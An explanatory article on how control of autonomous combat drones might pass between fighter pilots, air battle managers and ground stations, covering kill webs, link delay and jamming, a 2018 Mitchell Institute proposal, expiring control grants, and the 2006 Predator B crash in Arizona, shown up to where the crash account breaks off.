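# Passing control of an autonomous combat aircraft between pilots, air battle managers and ground stations

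## Who can command a drone in a kill web, and what "control" means

Since the 1990s, US Air Force pilots have flown uncrewed aircraft over war zones from consoles on the ground. With a newer generation of jet-powered combat drones, someone assigns a task, such as patrolling a stretch of sky, and onboard software known as mission autonomy flies the aircraft. The US term for such drones that work alongside crewed aircraft is Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA).

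Assigning the aircraft a task takes only a short message, so the task can come from the cockpit of a nearby fighter, a radar aircraft, a command centre, a laptop beside a runway, or software acting for any of these. The aircraft's controller is the person or system whose orders it currently accepts, and a handover transfers that role to another person or system. Air forces want several possible controllers because of how they now plan to carry out attacks.

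### From kill chain to kill web

The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps, called a kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American air power think tank, explains each step. Finding means noticing something that may be worth attacking. Fixing means establishing where it is, what it is and whose it is, which is not always obvious because friendly and hostile air forces both fly the Su-27 fighter. Tracking means keeping the target's position matched to its identity as it moves. If a radar loses a manoeuvring aircraft even for a moment, someone has to identify it again. Targeting means deciding which weapon, on which aircraft, to use against it. Engaging is the attack itself, and assessing is checking whether it worked.

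The model dates from the late 1990s, when General John Jumper wanted aircraft to hit newly discovered targets in under ten minutes. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a later strike that took about an hour. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber did not change course for the address until 2:48, and its bombs had left a crater there by 3:00.

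A kill chain usually runs through a fixed set of units, and losing one unit, or one radio link between two of them, can end the attack. In a kill web, any suitable sensor, decision-maker and weapon can combine for a particular target, and if one drops out another takes its place. In an example from the Mitchell Institute, a satellite detects something, and an airborne sensor fixes its position and tracks it. Battle managers in a ground centre decide what to do and assign a bomber, which attacks. None of these units needs to have worked with the others before.

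Parts of a kill web already exist. At a NATO exercise in April 2025, Dutch F-35 fighters found a group of surface-to-air missile systems and sent the data to Keystone, a Dutch command system. A rocket artillery unit then engaged the target, all within minutes, according to the manufacturer's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Cues Ground Artillery in 'Minutes' with New Data Gateway*. Defence Industry Europe's *Dutch F-35s achieve first live combat data exchange in Europe* reports that Keystone's software relayed the data from the jets to the artillery automatically.

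A drone in a kill web can be the sensor, the shooter or both, and the units it serves may change several times in one flight. It is therefore necessary to define exactly what a controller controls.

### Four rights under one word

"Control" of a drone can mean any of four things. The first is steering, either by setting the aircraft's heading, height and speed or by moving its stick and throttle directly. The second is setting its task, meaning where it should go and what it should do there. The third is directing its sensors by choosing where the camera or radar points. The fourth is engagement authority, the right to give the approval required before a weapon is used against a particular target. Each is a separate control authority, a right to give one class of orders, and the technology allows different people to hold them.

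Control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven armed drone with a 66-foot wingspan, is divided among several people. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) lists a basic crew of a pilot, who flies the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member, who operates the sensors and weapons. The military commander whom the flight supports sets its purpose. Benitez explains that approval to strike belongs to the commander of the air campaign or to someone with delegated authority, under rules that vary between operations. So when a Reaper circles a suspect vehicle, one person steers, another keeps the camera on the vehicle, a commander elsewhere has set the task, and an officer who may not be operating any of the equipment decides whether the crew can fire. Benitez thinks approval differs so much from the other parts of an attack that it should not count as a step in the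 kill chain.

The Air Force has used looser language than this. In the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), Major General Scott Jobe spoke of a pilot who would "take custody" of a drone, meaning hold all of its command and management functions, and conceded that the service had no good terminology yet. Custody in that sense combines functions that one pilot may not need or be allowed to hold. A fighter pilot who takes over a drone in mid-flight might need control of its task and sensors, but have no wish to steer it and no right to approve a shot. If the two parties to a handover understand custody differently, each may believe that the other holds some of these functions.

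### Links, delay and jamming

A data link carries orders to the aircraft and reports back. The simplest kind is a line-of-sight radio link. The radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so hills and the curve of the Earth block them. *Drone, Inc*, by the campaign group CorpWatch, puts the ground antenna's reach at about 170 miles around the base for both the Reaper and its smaller predecessor, the Predator. Height extends the range, which is one advantage of commanding a drone from another aircraft. Line-of-sight links are also quick. Link 16, a radio network that US forces use to exchange tactical data, has a delay of a few thousandths of a second.

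The signal has to go by satellite when the aircraft is beyond the horizon. A command from a console in the United States passes through ground networks, up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, and the video comes back the same way. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so the trip up and down takes roughly a quarter of a second at the speed of light. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (C2 is command and control) gives a typical range of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way. A pilot who moves the stick therefore waits between half a second and two seconds to see the result. Satellites in low orbit shorten the wait, but a direct radio link is still faster.

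Thirtyacre measured how such delays affect a dogfight. Twenty-nine experienced fighter pilots each flew twelve short fights in a virtual-reality simulator against a computer-flown opponent. Six began head-on at high speed and six side by side at low speed, with a different delay each time, including none. Scores ranged from 1, for a pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, to −1, for a pilot directly in front. In the fast fights, a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4, enough in Thirtyacre's judgement to turn an even match into a probable loss. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, they also had trouble controlling their airspeed because the throttle lagged too. The experiment may understate the effect of delay, since the pilots' aircraft was more agile than their opponent's and they used the extra performance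 to escape bad positions.

Landing, like dogfighting, takes small, quick corrections, which are hard to make over a satellite link because of the delay. "The time delay is not optimal for taking off and recovering aircraft," a Predator pilot told U.S. Air Forces Central. Each sortie therefore traditionally needed two crews and two handovers. A launch crew near the runway took the aircraft up by line-of-sight radio and handed it to a crew in the United States, who flew the mission by satellite and handed it back for the landing. This practice is changing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* describes student crews who landed two Reapers in North Dakota with no local control crew. An onboard autopilot made the quick corrections, and the distant crews remained responsible for safety.

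An enemy can degrade any of these links. Jamming means transmitting noise on a link's frequencies so that the receiver cannot pick out the message. The Mitchell Institute expects China's armed forces to do this on a large scale, because their doctrine of "system destruction" targets the networks that hold an opposing force together. Defences include narrow beams, rapid changes of frequency, and networks that reroute messages through other aircraft. The Mitchell Institute warns that even intermittent loss of a link could stop many attacks from going through. When valid messages from the controller stop arriving altogether, a state called lost link, the aircraft switches to a programmed fallback behaviour such as waiting, returning to base or ending the flight.

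### Flying the aircraft, or giving it something to do

A Reaper pilot's steering commands pass through the link, so any delay in the link delays the aircraft's response. An aircraft with mission autonomy steers itself using onboard software. In April 2026 US airmen flew Anduril's YFQ-44A, a CCA prototype, from a ruggedised laptop. They uploaded a mission plan, told the aircraft to taxi and take off, and gave it new tasks in the air. Air Force Times quotes an Anduril executive as saying "there is no operator with a stick and throttle" behind the scenes. A rival prototype, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, flew for more than four hours on what Military Embedded Systems calls mission-level commands. A human operator sent the commands from the ground, while Collins Aerospace software worked with the flight controls.

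Jobe gave examples of these commands in 2022. An F-35 pilot in flight might tell a drone to fly in formation, with the spacing and other parameters already set, or to hold an orbit at a given altitude. An order to orbit works just as well if it arrives a second late, and it stays valid through a short break in the link because the aircraft can carry on with the last task it received. One person can in principle manage several aircraft this way, which would be unworkable if each had to be flown with a stick and throttle.

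The drawback is that the controller no longer decides exactly how the aircraft moves, and so has to know how the software will interpret an order. Major General Heather Pringle, who then commanded the Air Force Research Laboratory, said at the same U.S. Air Force briefing that people need to understand what state the system is in, what it is doing and what it is not doing. This matters a good deal in a handover. The incoming controller of a Reaper can take the controls and feel responsible for where it goes next, but the incoming controller of a tasked aircraft inherits an instruction that someone else gave, perhaps twenty minutes ago, and that the software is still carrying out.

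### The possible controllers

The fighter pilot is usually the controller closest to the drone. A short line-of-sight link connects the two aircraft, and the pilot has a first-hand picture of the local fight from the fighter's sensors and the view outside. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in flight in early October 2026. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) says the pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave high-level directives, so in the terms used above, the pilot was tasking the drone rather than steering it.

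A fighter pilot already has an aircraft to fly and may be under fire. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said in December 2026 that the mental load on operators in general was "literally overwhelming". *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports his concern that CCAs will add still more data for someone who must make lethal decisions during combat.

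An air battle manager is an officer who directs many aircraft without flying any of them, from a radar aircraft such as the E-7 or from a centre on the ground. Battle managers have a much wider view than a pilot. Brown, in *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo*, quotes a squadron commander who describes data arriving from across a theatre or across the globe. A battle manager in the air can use line-of-sight radio if the drone is within range, while one in a distant ground centre depends on relays or satellites. The Mitchell Institute thinks that battle managers already risk being overloaded, even though they don't have to fly, and wants software to take over chores such as matching weapons to targets. There is some evidence that battle managers can command drones. By late 2022, E-7 battle managers, along with F-22 and F-35 pilots, had commanded simulated CCAs in exercises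 that included interceptions and missile shots.

A ground crew can give one aircraft nearly full attention. Reaper crews divide the work between two people, adding a mission coordinator when they need one. But they know the aircraft's surroundings only through its cameras and instruments, over the data link. A crew on another continent also has the longest and slowest link. The airmen with the laptop at the YFQ-44A's base are a ground station too, with less equipment and a shorter link while the aircraft stays nearby.

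Onboard software needs no link to the aircraft, so jamming cannot cut it off. It has the aircraft's own sensor readings and whatever the network last sent. It does not tire, but it can only do what its developers prepared it to do. In 2022 the Air Force generals ruled out letting it decide on its own when to shoot.

No controller is best in every respect. The pilot has the quickest link to the drone but the least attention to spare, while a distant ground crew has the slowest link but the most attention to spare.

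### In the loop and on the loop

Of the rights involved in controlling a drone, the right to approve the use of a weapon draws the most public concern, and it has its own vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the usual phrases in terms of US military policy. With a human in the loop, the weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. This includes a missile that guides itself after launch, because a person chose its target. With a human on the loop, the system can select and engage targets itself, while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system can do this without further human intervention after activation.

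People in the field sometimes blur the difference between a human "in the loop", who must select each target, and a human "on the loop", who can only call an attack off. At the 2022 briefing Jobe promised a human in the loop for the foreseeable future and, a moment later, a human "in or on the loop". Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel was firmer, saying that a person would consent to weapons leaving the aircraft. If the data link is jammed, a drone that needs a person to select each target can't begin a new attack, but where a person can only call an attack off, the order to stop may arrive too late or not at all.

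## The 2018 proposal: pilot first, then battle manager, then ground station

In *Manned-Unmanned Aircraft Teaming*, a Mitchell Institute paper published in July 2018, Birkey, Deptula and Stutzriem described in a few sentences how control of a drone might pass from a pilot to an air battle manager and then to a ground station. They mainly argued that the US Air Force had too few fighters and bombers and could add some cheaply by taking retired F-16s out of desert storage, fitting them with mission autonomy and flying them alongside crewed aircraft. Boeing was already turning old F-16s into target drones for about $1.4 million each.

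The 2018 proposal first gives command of the drone to the pilot of a crewed aircraft (p. 9). An air battle manager aboard an E-3 or E-8, or a ground station, could take over if that pilot has too much to do, loses the link, or can't continue for some other reason, such as an enemy shooting down the aircraft. The E-3, also called AWACS, is a radar aircraft that monitors the airspace and carries battle managers. The E-8, also called JSTARS, did a similar job for targets on the ground. If every link fails, the drone continues alone, provided its software can complete the mission unaided. Otherwise it follows a fallback behaviour, which the proposal calls "a failsafe set of instructions".

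The passage has no supporting endnote. It sketches an idea for the Air Force to try, so it would be unfair to read it as a specification. But it gives enough detail to analyze, because it names the controllers in order and the events that would move a drone from one to the next.

Birkey and colleagues loosen this order almost immediately, writing that no single method should be the default and that "any authorized user" with a data link should be able to work with the drone. They reason that early drones might need human permission to attack, and a pilot in the middle of a fight may have no time to give it, so it helps if other people can. This differs from a line of succession, in which a battle manager waits until the pilot is unavailable. If any authorized user can work with the drone, a battle manager and a pilot may both want it at the same moment, and the paper has no rule for choosing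 between them.

### The research behind the passage

Birkey and colleagues expected the technology to come from the Air Force Research Laboratory and from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. They describe two tests, called Have Raider, that the laboratory ran with Lockheed Martin. Software flew an F-16 while a pilot stayed in the cockpit as a backup. In 2015 the aircraft flew with an ordinary F-16 and struck a target chosen in advance. In 2017 it detected an unexpected threat, departed from its plan in order to strike it, and then rejoined formation. This is some evidence that a drone could continue a mission on its own, though the testers had designed the scenario.

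The work closest to the passage was DARPA's Distributed Battle Management programme, or DBM. Jarrod Kallberg, who managed its development at BAE Systems, told C4ISRNET (2018) that crews depend so heavily on communication that they often have to "scrub the mission" when it fails. DARPA's *DBM* page describes the programme's decision aids for pilots and airborne battle managers, which are installed on each aircraft so that planning does not depend on a central computer. All the aircraft take off with the same plan. Each one's software holds the final objective as well as the list of steps, so it can reorder the steps when something changes. It also monitors the network and, when a link opens, sends the most important data first.

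DARPA and the laboratory tested the software over 11 days in September 2017. According to Birkey and colleagues, teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft completed air-to-air missions against simulated threats, sometimes with degraded links. Shephard Media's *BAE demonstrates new DBM software* lists "interchangeable roles" among the features, the closest any description of DBM comes to passing command around a team. The last demonstration took place in April 2019. BAE Systems' *Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program successfully concludes* (2020) describes two fighter pilots planning a ground strike with up to 14 uncrewed vehicles, but does not specify how many of the 14 were real. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, and BAE Systems has reused parts of the software, including those for sharing data across a team and for matching weapons and sensors to targets.

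Another DARPA project, described in *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), tested a group of drones at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. A mission commander supervised the drones at first. After communications degraded, they continued to share information and divide up the work among themselves.

The phrase "adaptive kill webs" in the passage from Birkey and colleagues also appears in the description of a third DARPA programme, Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK). ACK had barely begun when the paper came out in July 2018. DARPA posted the call for proposals on 20 July, according to HigherGov's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-webs (ACK)* (2018). The programme borrows from online commerce. A commander who needs something done to a target is a buyer, and the aircraft, ships, satellites or other units that could help are sellers. Software that DARPA's *ACK*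 page calls a "virtual liaison" represents the units in the market, and the commander picks from the offers. A unit can offer an effect without revealing how it would produce it, which matters when its equipment is secret. Tim Grayson, then a DARPA office director, told C4ISRNET (2020) that the tool would look for a "good enough" option. The Air Force used it in a large exercise with live aircraft and ships from 31 August to 4 September 2020, according to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020).

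ACK helps a commander decide which drone to ask for, and DBM helps the drone's team keep working when the links are bad. If the commander chooses a drone that a fighter pilot is already using, the drone must stop accepting the pilot's orders and start accepting someone else's, but DARPA's descriptions of the two programmes contain no procedure for this switch. DARPA does note that each part of the armed forces has its own authorities and missions, so lending an asset has drawbacks that the borrower can't easily see.

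### What became of the radar aircraft

The battle manager's place in the order depended on two aircraft types, one of which, the E-8, has since been retired. The last E-8 left Robins Air Force Base in Georgia on 15 November 2023. The Aviationist's *USAF Retires Last E-8C JSTARS* (2023) describes its replacement as a network of satellites, aircraft sensors and ground radars.

The Air Force had 31 E-3s in 2023. Defense Daily's *Defense Appropriations Conferees Provide $900 Million Boost For Boeing E-7 Wedgetail* reports that it retired 15 of them and might keep the other 16 until 2033. An Iranian attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 27 March 2026 destroyed one of those 16, leaving 15. Rogoway (2026) published pictures of the wreck in *Images Show E-3 Sentry Totally Destroyed From Iranian Strike (Updated)*.

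The intended successor is the E-7, which is based on the Boeing 737 and already flies with the Australian air force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Asking for $1.5B to Fund E-7 in 2027* traces its recent history. The Air Force set out to buy up to 26. The Pentagon then tried to cut all funding from the 2026 budget, but Congress restored it. The first version of the 2027 budget also had no money for the aircraft. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed that decision in May 2026, and the plan was then to buy seven, two of them prototypes. House appropriators backed $1.55 billion in June, according to Scanlon (2026) in *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye*. In August the Air Force was still looking for companies to build its training devices, according to Singsit (2026) in *US Air Force launches market research for E-7 Wedgetail flight trainers*.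 The Mitchell Institute has a stake in this argument. Its parent body, the Air & Space Forces Association, welcomed the Pentagon's change of mind in a statement that said the two organisations had helped persuade Congress to save the E-7 (AFA, 2026).

The air battle manager, second in the 2018 order, is now much scarcer than the proposal assumed, and an enemy can remove it before the fighting reaches the pilot. The E-3 in Saudi Arabia was at its base when it was attacked. Renwick (2026), in *Eyes Above the Battlespace*, thinks large radar aircraft are so vulnerable that distributed and perhaps uncrewed systems will probably replace them. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Congress that the service had planned to use satellites instead of the E-7. Satellites can supply the radar picture, but the battle managers using it would then be on the ground, which would make them much like another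 ground station for the drone.

### The passage as a state diagram

A state diagram shows the conditions a machine can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A diagram of the 2018 proposal would have five states: the drone is controlled by the pilot, controlled by a battle manager, controlled by a ground station, carrying on alone, or following its failsafe instructions.

Most of the triggers in the table below come from Birkey and colleagues, who do not say who may start a transfer or who must accept it. The columns for those two roles therefore list plausible candidates. The last two rows are not in the passage, but any real system would need them.

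| From | To | Trigger | Who could start it | Who must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Battle manager | Pilot has too much to do | Pilot, battle manager, or software that estimates workload | Battle manager |
| Pilot | Battle manager | Pilot cut off or dead | Battle manager or the drone | Battle manager |
| Pilot or battle manager | Ground station | No battle manager available | Outgoing controller, ground crew or the drone | Ground crew |
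| Any controller | Carrying on alone | All links gone, mission within the software's ability | The drone | Nobody |
| Any controller, or carrying on alone | Failsafe | All links gone, mission beyond the software's ability | The drone | Nobody |
| Battle manager or ground station | Pilot | Pilot available again | Unclear | Unclear |
| Carrying on alone, or failsafe | Any controller | A link returns | Unclear | Unclear |

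The first two rows need opposite rules because an overloaded pilot can still agree to give up the drone, while a dead pilot can't. If the system requires the outgoing controller's consent, nobody can take over a drone whose pilot has died. If it lets a battle manager take the drone without consent, the battle manager can also take it from a pilot who is busy because the two aircraft are in the middle of an attack. The sensible compromise is to require consent while the pilot's link works and drop the requirement when it fails, but this depends heavily on knowing whether the link has failed.

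Acceptance matters because battle managers get busy too. If a drone transfers automatically to someone who is handling six other aircraft, nobody is really controlling it. While the drone waits for an answer, it is in none of the five states, so it needs a sixth, in which one person has offered control and nobody has yet taken it. The safest rule is probably that the old controller keeps the drone until the new one accepts. If the old controller is dead, the drone carries on with its last task while it waits, and after a time limit it tries the next person or falls back.

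Returning control to the pilot is difficult. Suppose the pilot's link fails for 40 seconds and a battle manager takes control of the drone. When the link recovers, the pilot may well assume that nothing has changed. The system could return control automatically, since the pilot comes first in the order, but an intermittent link would then switch control repeatedly between the two. Leaving the drone with the battle manager until both people agree to a handover is more stable, but the pilot may have no time for that conversation.

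The passage also treats control as a single thing, but in 2018 the US Army was already dividing it. Crews of Apache attack helicopters could point the sensors of a Gray Eagle, a drone similar to the Predator, and watch its video, but Birkey and colleagues note that they could not yet fire its weapons or steer it. When different people control a drone's steering, tasking, sensors and engagement authority, each function needs its own diagram. Birkey and colleagues also, confusingly, call the hands-on flying of a Reaper "human in the loop" and the occasional inputs to a Global Hawk, a long-range reconnaissance drone, "human on the loop", though those phrases normally refer to approving attacks.

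### What silence can mean

Most rows in the table depend on someone noticing that messages have stopped. But messages can stop for several reasons, and the drone's receiver picks up nothing that would distinguish them.

If the pilot is dead, a battle manager should take control of the drone soon. If an enemy is jamming the link, the pilot is alive, probably still sending orders, and would not expect the drone to turn away. The pilot may also have stopped transmitting on purpose, since an enemy can locate a stealth aircraft by its radio signal. In that case the drone should continue with the plan. A battle manager who took over would disrupt a working plan and might prompt the drone to transmit a reply close to a fighter that is trying to hide. A broken receiver on the drone would cause the same loss of contact, but nobody could take over.

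Other evidence can narrow this down. Jamming usually produces a lot of noise at the receiver, while a silent radio does not. The battle manager may also still see the fighter on radar. But a pilot can die during heavy jamming, and a stealth fighter is hard to see on radar, so the battle manager will sometimes have to guess.

A wrong guess can leave two people each believing that they control the drone. For example, if jamming cuts the pilot's link, the battle manager may take the drone and send it south. The pilot hears nothing about this and still counts on the drone to cover the north. When the jamming lifts, both of them give it orders. A single lost or misunderstood message can also leave nobody in charge of the drone. The pilot may call the battle manager by voice, say "take it", and turn to other things. If the battle manager hears only half the call, or thinks it concerns a different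 drone, neither of them is watching it.

Orders can also arrive late, because a message sent through relay aircraft can wait in a queue while a link is down. If the pilot told the drone to go north just before losing contact, that order may arrive after the battle manager has sent the drone south. A drone that obeys the latest message to reach it will then turn back north.

Four years later, the Mitchell Institute found that much of this was still undone. In *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, Penney (2022) wrote that the Air Force had not developed concepts for how people and CCAs would work as a team. One Air Force operator told Penney that, as something to take to war, CCAs were "not much farther along than PowerPoint". Penney urged the Air Force to prepare "comm-out" plans for drones with no working link.

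### A grant that expires

Computers that share files over an unreliable network face the same difficulties. The standard remedy in software engineering is a lease, which gives one computer the right to change a file for a short time only. To keep that right, the computer must renew the lease before it expires. The 2018 paper does not propose leases for drones, but they would fill the gap well.

The drone's software would keep a single record of the current grant of control, listing its number, who holds it, and when it expires. While the pilot holds the grant, the fighter sends a renewal message every second, and each one that arrives extends the grant by a few seconds. If the renewals stop, the grant lapses and the drone can issue a new one to somebody else. Each new grant takes the next number. Every order must carry the number of the grant under which the controller sent it, and the drone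 discards any order with an old number.

Suppose the pilot holds grant 41, and grants lapse after five seconds without a renewal. At 14:02:00 the pilot orders the drone north, but a relay delays the message. Jamming then blocks the renewals, and grant 41 lapses at 14:02:05. The battle manager requests control of the drone, receives grant 42 at 14:02:08, and sends it south. At 14:02:20 the pilot's order arrives with the number 41 attached, and the drone discards it. Orders also need their own serial numbers, because two messages from the same pilot can arrive in the wrong sequence.

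The drone, which has to act on the orders, keeps the only record of who has control. This means there is never more than one holder, and the pilot and the battle manager don't need to be in contact with each other. If the cockpit and the radar aircraft each kept a record, a break in the link between them could leave the two records in disagreement, with each screen showing its own user in control.

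The cockpit can run a timer too. It should count from when the cockpit sent the last renewal that the drone acknowledged. The drone counts from when it received that renewal, which is slightly later, so the cockpit's timer always runs out first. The pilot's display can therefore show that the pilot no longer has control before anyone else can take it. This relies on the two clocks running at nearly the same rate, which is easy over five seconds.

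An enemy could guess that grant number 43 follows 42, so the drone also needs cryptographic proof of who sent each message. Birkey and colleagues write that aircrews must be able to trust an armed drone not to cede control to an adversary.

The scheme can't ensure that people know who has control. A pilot looking over one shoulder for a missile won't see a display change colour. The message telling the battle manager about grant 42 can also get lost, leaving the battle manager in control of the drone without knowing it. Asking for a confirmation doesn't solve this, because the confirmation can get lost too, and so can any confirmation of that. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and they have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both ends certain that they agree. Two pilots in the same aircraft avoid the problem because they can rely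 on hearing each other when one says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control".

Another weakness of automatic renewals is that they show only that the fighter's computer and radio are working. The aircraft would keep renewing the grant even if the pilot were unconscious or too busy to think about the drone. The pilot could be required to press a button periodically, but that would add to a busy pilot's workload. Timed grants therefore do little about overload, the first trigger on the 2018 list, which has to be measured in some other way.

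They also clash with radio silence, because they require a message every second. A pilot could ask for a longer grant before going quiet, perhaps ten minutes. But if the pilot died within the first minute, the grant would still have at least nine minutes left, long enough for a jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour to cover 135 kilometres. Letting a battle manager override the long grant would shorten the wait, but it would also bring back the problem of a pilot who doesn't know that someone else has taken control of the drone.

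### How many missed messages?

Somebody has to choose how long the drone waits before a grant of control lapses. If the wait is too short, ordinary radio glitches will repeatedly take the drone away from a healthy pilot, but if it is too long, a drone that has lost its controller will keep flying with nobody in charge. The calculation below illustrates this trade-off with figures that don't describe any real link.

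Suppose the fighter sends one renewal a second and each message independently has a 10% chance of being lost. The grant lapses after a set number of consecutive misses, so it can lapse by chance while the pilot is alive and the radio is working. How often this happens depends on the number of misses allowed.

The drone misses a message every 10 seconds on average. To miss two in a row, it must first miss one and then wait one more second for the next message, so each attempt takes an average of 10 + 1 seconds. Nine times out of ten the next message arrives and the count restarts from zero, so it takes ten attempts on average, or (10 + 1) × 10 = 110 seconds. The same step works for any longer run. If E is the average wait for a run of a given length and *p* is the chance of losing a message, the average wait for a run one longer is (E + 1) / *p*.

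| Misses in a row before the grant lapses | Average time between false alarms | Distance flown at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 seconds | 500 m |
| 3 | 1,110 seconds (about 18 minutes) | 750 m |
| 4 | 11,110 seconds (about 3 hours) | 1,000 m |
| 5 | 111,110 seconds (about 31 hours) | 1,250 m |

The distance is how far the jet travels between the last message it received and the moment the rule acts. Each extra miss the rule allows adds 250 metres and makes false alarms about ten times rarer, which seems worthwhile. On a four-hour flight, a rule of three would wrongly take the drone away from its pilot about 13 times, while a rule of five would do so on roughly one flight in eight. With four drones on separate links, a pilot under the rule of three would wrongly lose control of one every four or five minutes.

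The trade-off depends on the share of messages lost. At 20%, the rule of five gives a false alarm about every 65 minutes instead of every 31 hours. At 50%, it gives one about every minute.

It depends even more on the assumption that each loss is independent of the last, which is false under jamming, because every message sent while the jammer is transmitting is lost. If a jammer is on for 10 seconds in every 100, the average loss rate is still 10%, but the losses come ten in a row. The rule of five is then triggered every 100 seconds, over a thousand times as often as the table suggests. These are arguably not false alarms, since the link really has failed, but the pilot is alive and could carry on a few seconds later.

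Runs of losses can also occur without jamming. A drone that banks may put its own wing between the antenna and the fighter, and a hill can block a line-of-sight link for as long as the drone is behind it. Jamming is harder to allow for because an enemy can adapt. To ride out a ten-second burst, the drone would have to tolerate at least ten misses and act on the eleventh, by which time it has flown 2,750 metres. An enemy who works out how many misses the drone tolerates can then jam for 11 seconds.

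Any threshold for missed renewals has this problem, so it makes sense for the drone to respond in stages. After three misses, it could continue its current task but start no new attack, which would do little harm if the pilot came back a second later. Only after a longer silence would it let the grant lapse and accept a battle manager. Renewals are also tiny messages, so software like DBM's, which sends the most important data first whenever a link opens, could send them before other data. More of them would then get through in the gaps between bursts, though not during the bursts.

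## A handover that stopped the engine: the 2006 Predator B crash in Arizona

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone glided into a hillside in the Arizona desert, roughly 10 nautical miles from Nogales airport and within 100 yards of a house. The crash injured nobody. The aircraft, a type the Air Force calls the MQ-9 Reaper, belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, which used it to watch the southern border. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract. Seventeen minutes before the crash, the pilot had moved control from one console to the one beside it, and the engine had stopped within seconds.

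Numbered, expiring grants of control would not have prevented this crash, because nobody doubted whose orders the drone should obey. Its only pilot moved to a second console without knowing that a lever there was already in the position that cuts off the fuel.

### One lever, two meanings

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. According to its *Brief of Accident* (2007), the ground station at Libby Army Airfield had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot normally flew the aircraft from one, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Either console could control the aircraft or the camera, so a pilot whose console failed could move to the other one.

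Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on the job that the console was doing at the time.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Back | Engine off, propeller blades turned edge-on to cut drag | Closes the iris |

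Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, which was sensible for camera work. When control of the aircraft switched to the camera console, that position shut down the engine without anyone moving the lever.

The pilot had little experience of this arrangement, having flown the Predator B for only 27 hours. He had flown the smaller Predator A for 519 hours, but its console has no condition lever. His training record listed five exercises he had not done, including handovers on the ground and in the air.

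### The night of the accident

The ground station's log listed 16 console freezes, or "lockups", since 12 December 2005. Two of them helped delay the evening's takeoff by nearly two hours. A technician restored the link by swapping the main processor cards between the two consoles. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, warned that such a swap may simply move the fault to the backup console.

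The accident pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3:00 a.m. Some time in the next half hour, his lower screen went blank and came back with frozen data. The Border Patrol agent at the camera console, an avionics technician and a sensor operator were also in the ground station. The technician told the pilot to switch consoles, then went to the back of the room to record which programs were running. When he returned, the pilot was on a mobile phone to his instructor, and the technician told him again to switch. The agent gave up the camera seat and left the ground station.

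Customs and Border Protection had let this pilot fly only if the instructor was in the room, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp. The checklist also called for a pilot in each seat during a switch of control. Customs and Border Protection allowed the technician to act as the second pilot, but the pilot made the switch alone.

He did not open the checklist. From memory, he checked its first two items, that the stability system was on and that the ignition was "hot". The third item was the condition lever, and the last two were the speed and power levers. He told investigators that he had been in a hurry. The autopilot was holding the aircraft's height, speed and heading, so he probably had time to read all five items.

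The third item might have confused him anyway. It reads "STOP & FEATHER - Match Receiving PSO", where PSO means the pilot or sensor operator's station. A hurried reader could take that as an instruction to set the old console to match the new one, which is the reverse of the correct instruction in the sentence above the list.

The NTSB pieced together what followed from the ground station's recordings, radar data and air traffic control.

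| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
| 3:32:58 | The recording shows its condition lever in the stop position |
| 3:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears |
| 3:33:15 | The camera's video stops |
| 3:33:48 | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up and then down |
| 3:34:11 | The aircraft starts a left turn |
| 3:35:03 | The ground station loses all data from the aircraft |
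| 3:39:45 | An air traffic controller tells the pilot that radar contact has gone |
| 3:40 | The pilot reports that the data link has failed |
| 3:49 | A radar picks up the aircraft for the last time |
| About 3:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

For two minutes after the switch, the ground station was still receiving data. The second console was working, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly seen what was wrong. But the screen in front of him did not show engine data, because camera operators don't use it. A lower screen showed the engine warning among several others, in no order of importance. An alarm sounded, but the system used one tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had failed. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why, and he decided the second console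 had frozen as well.

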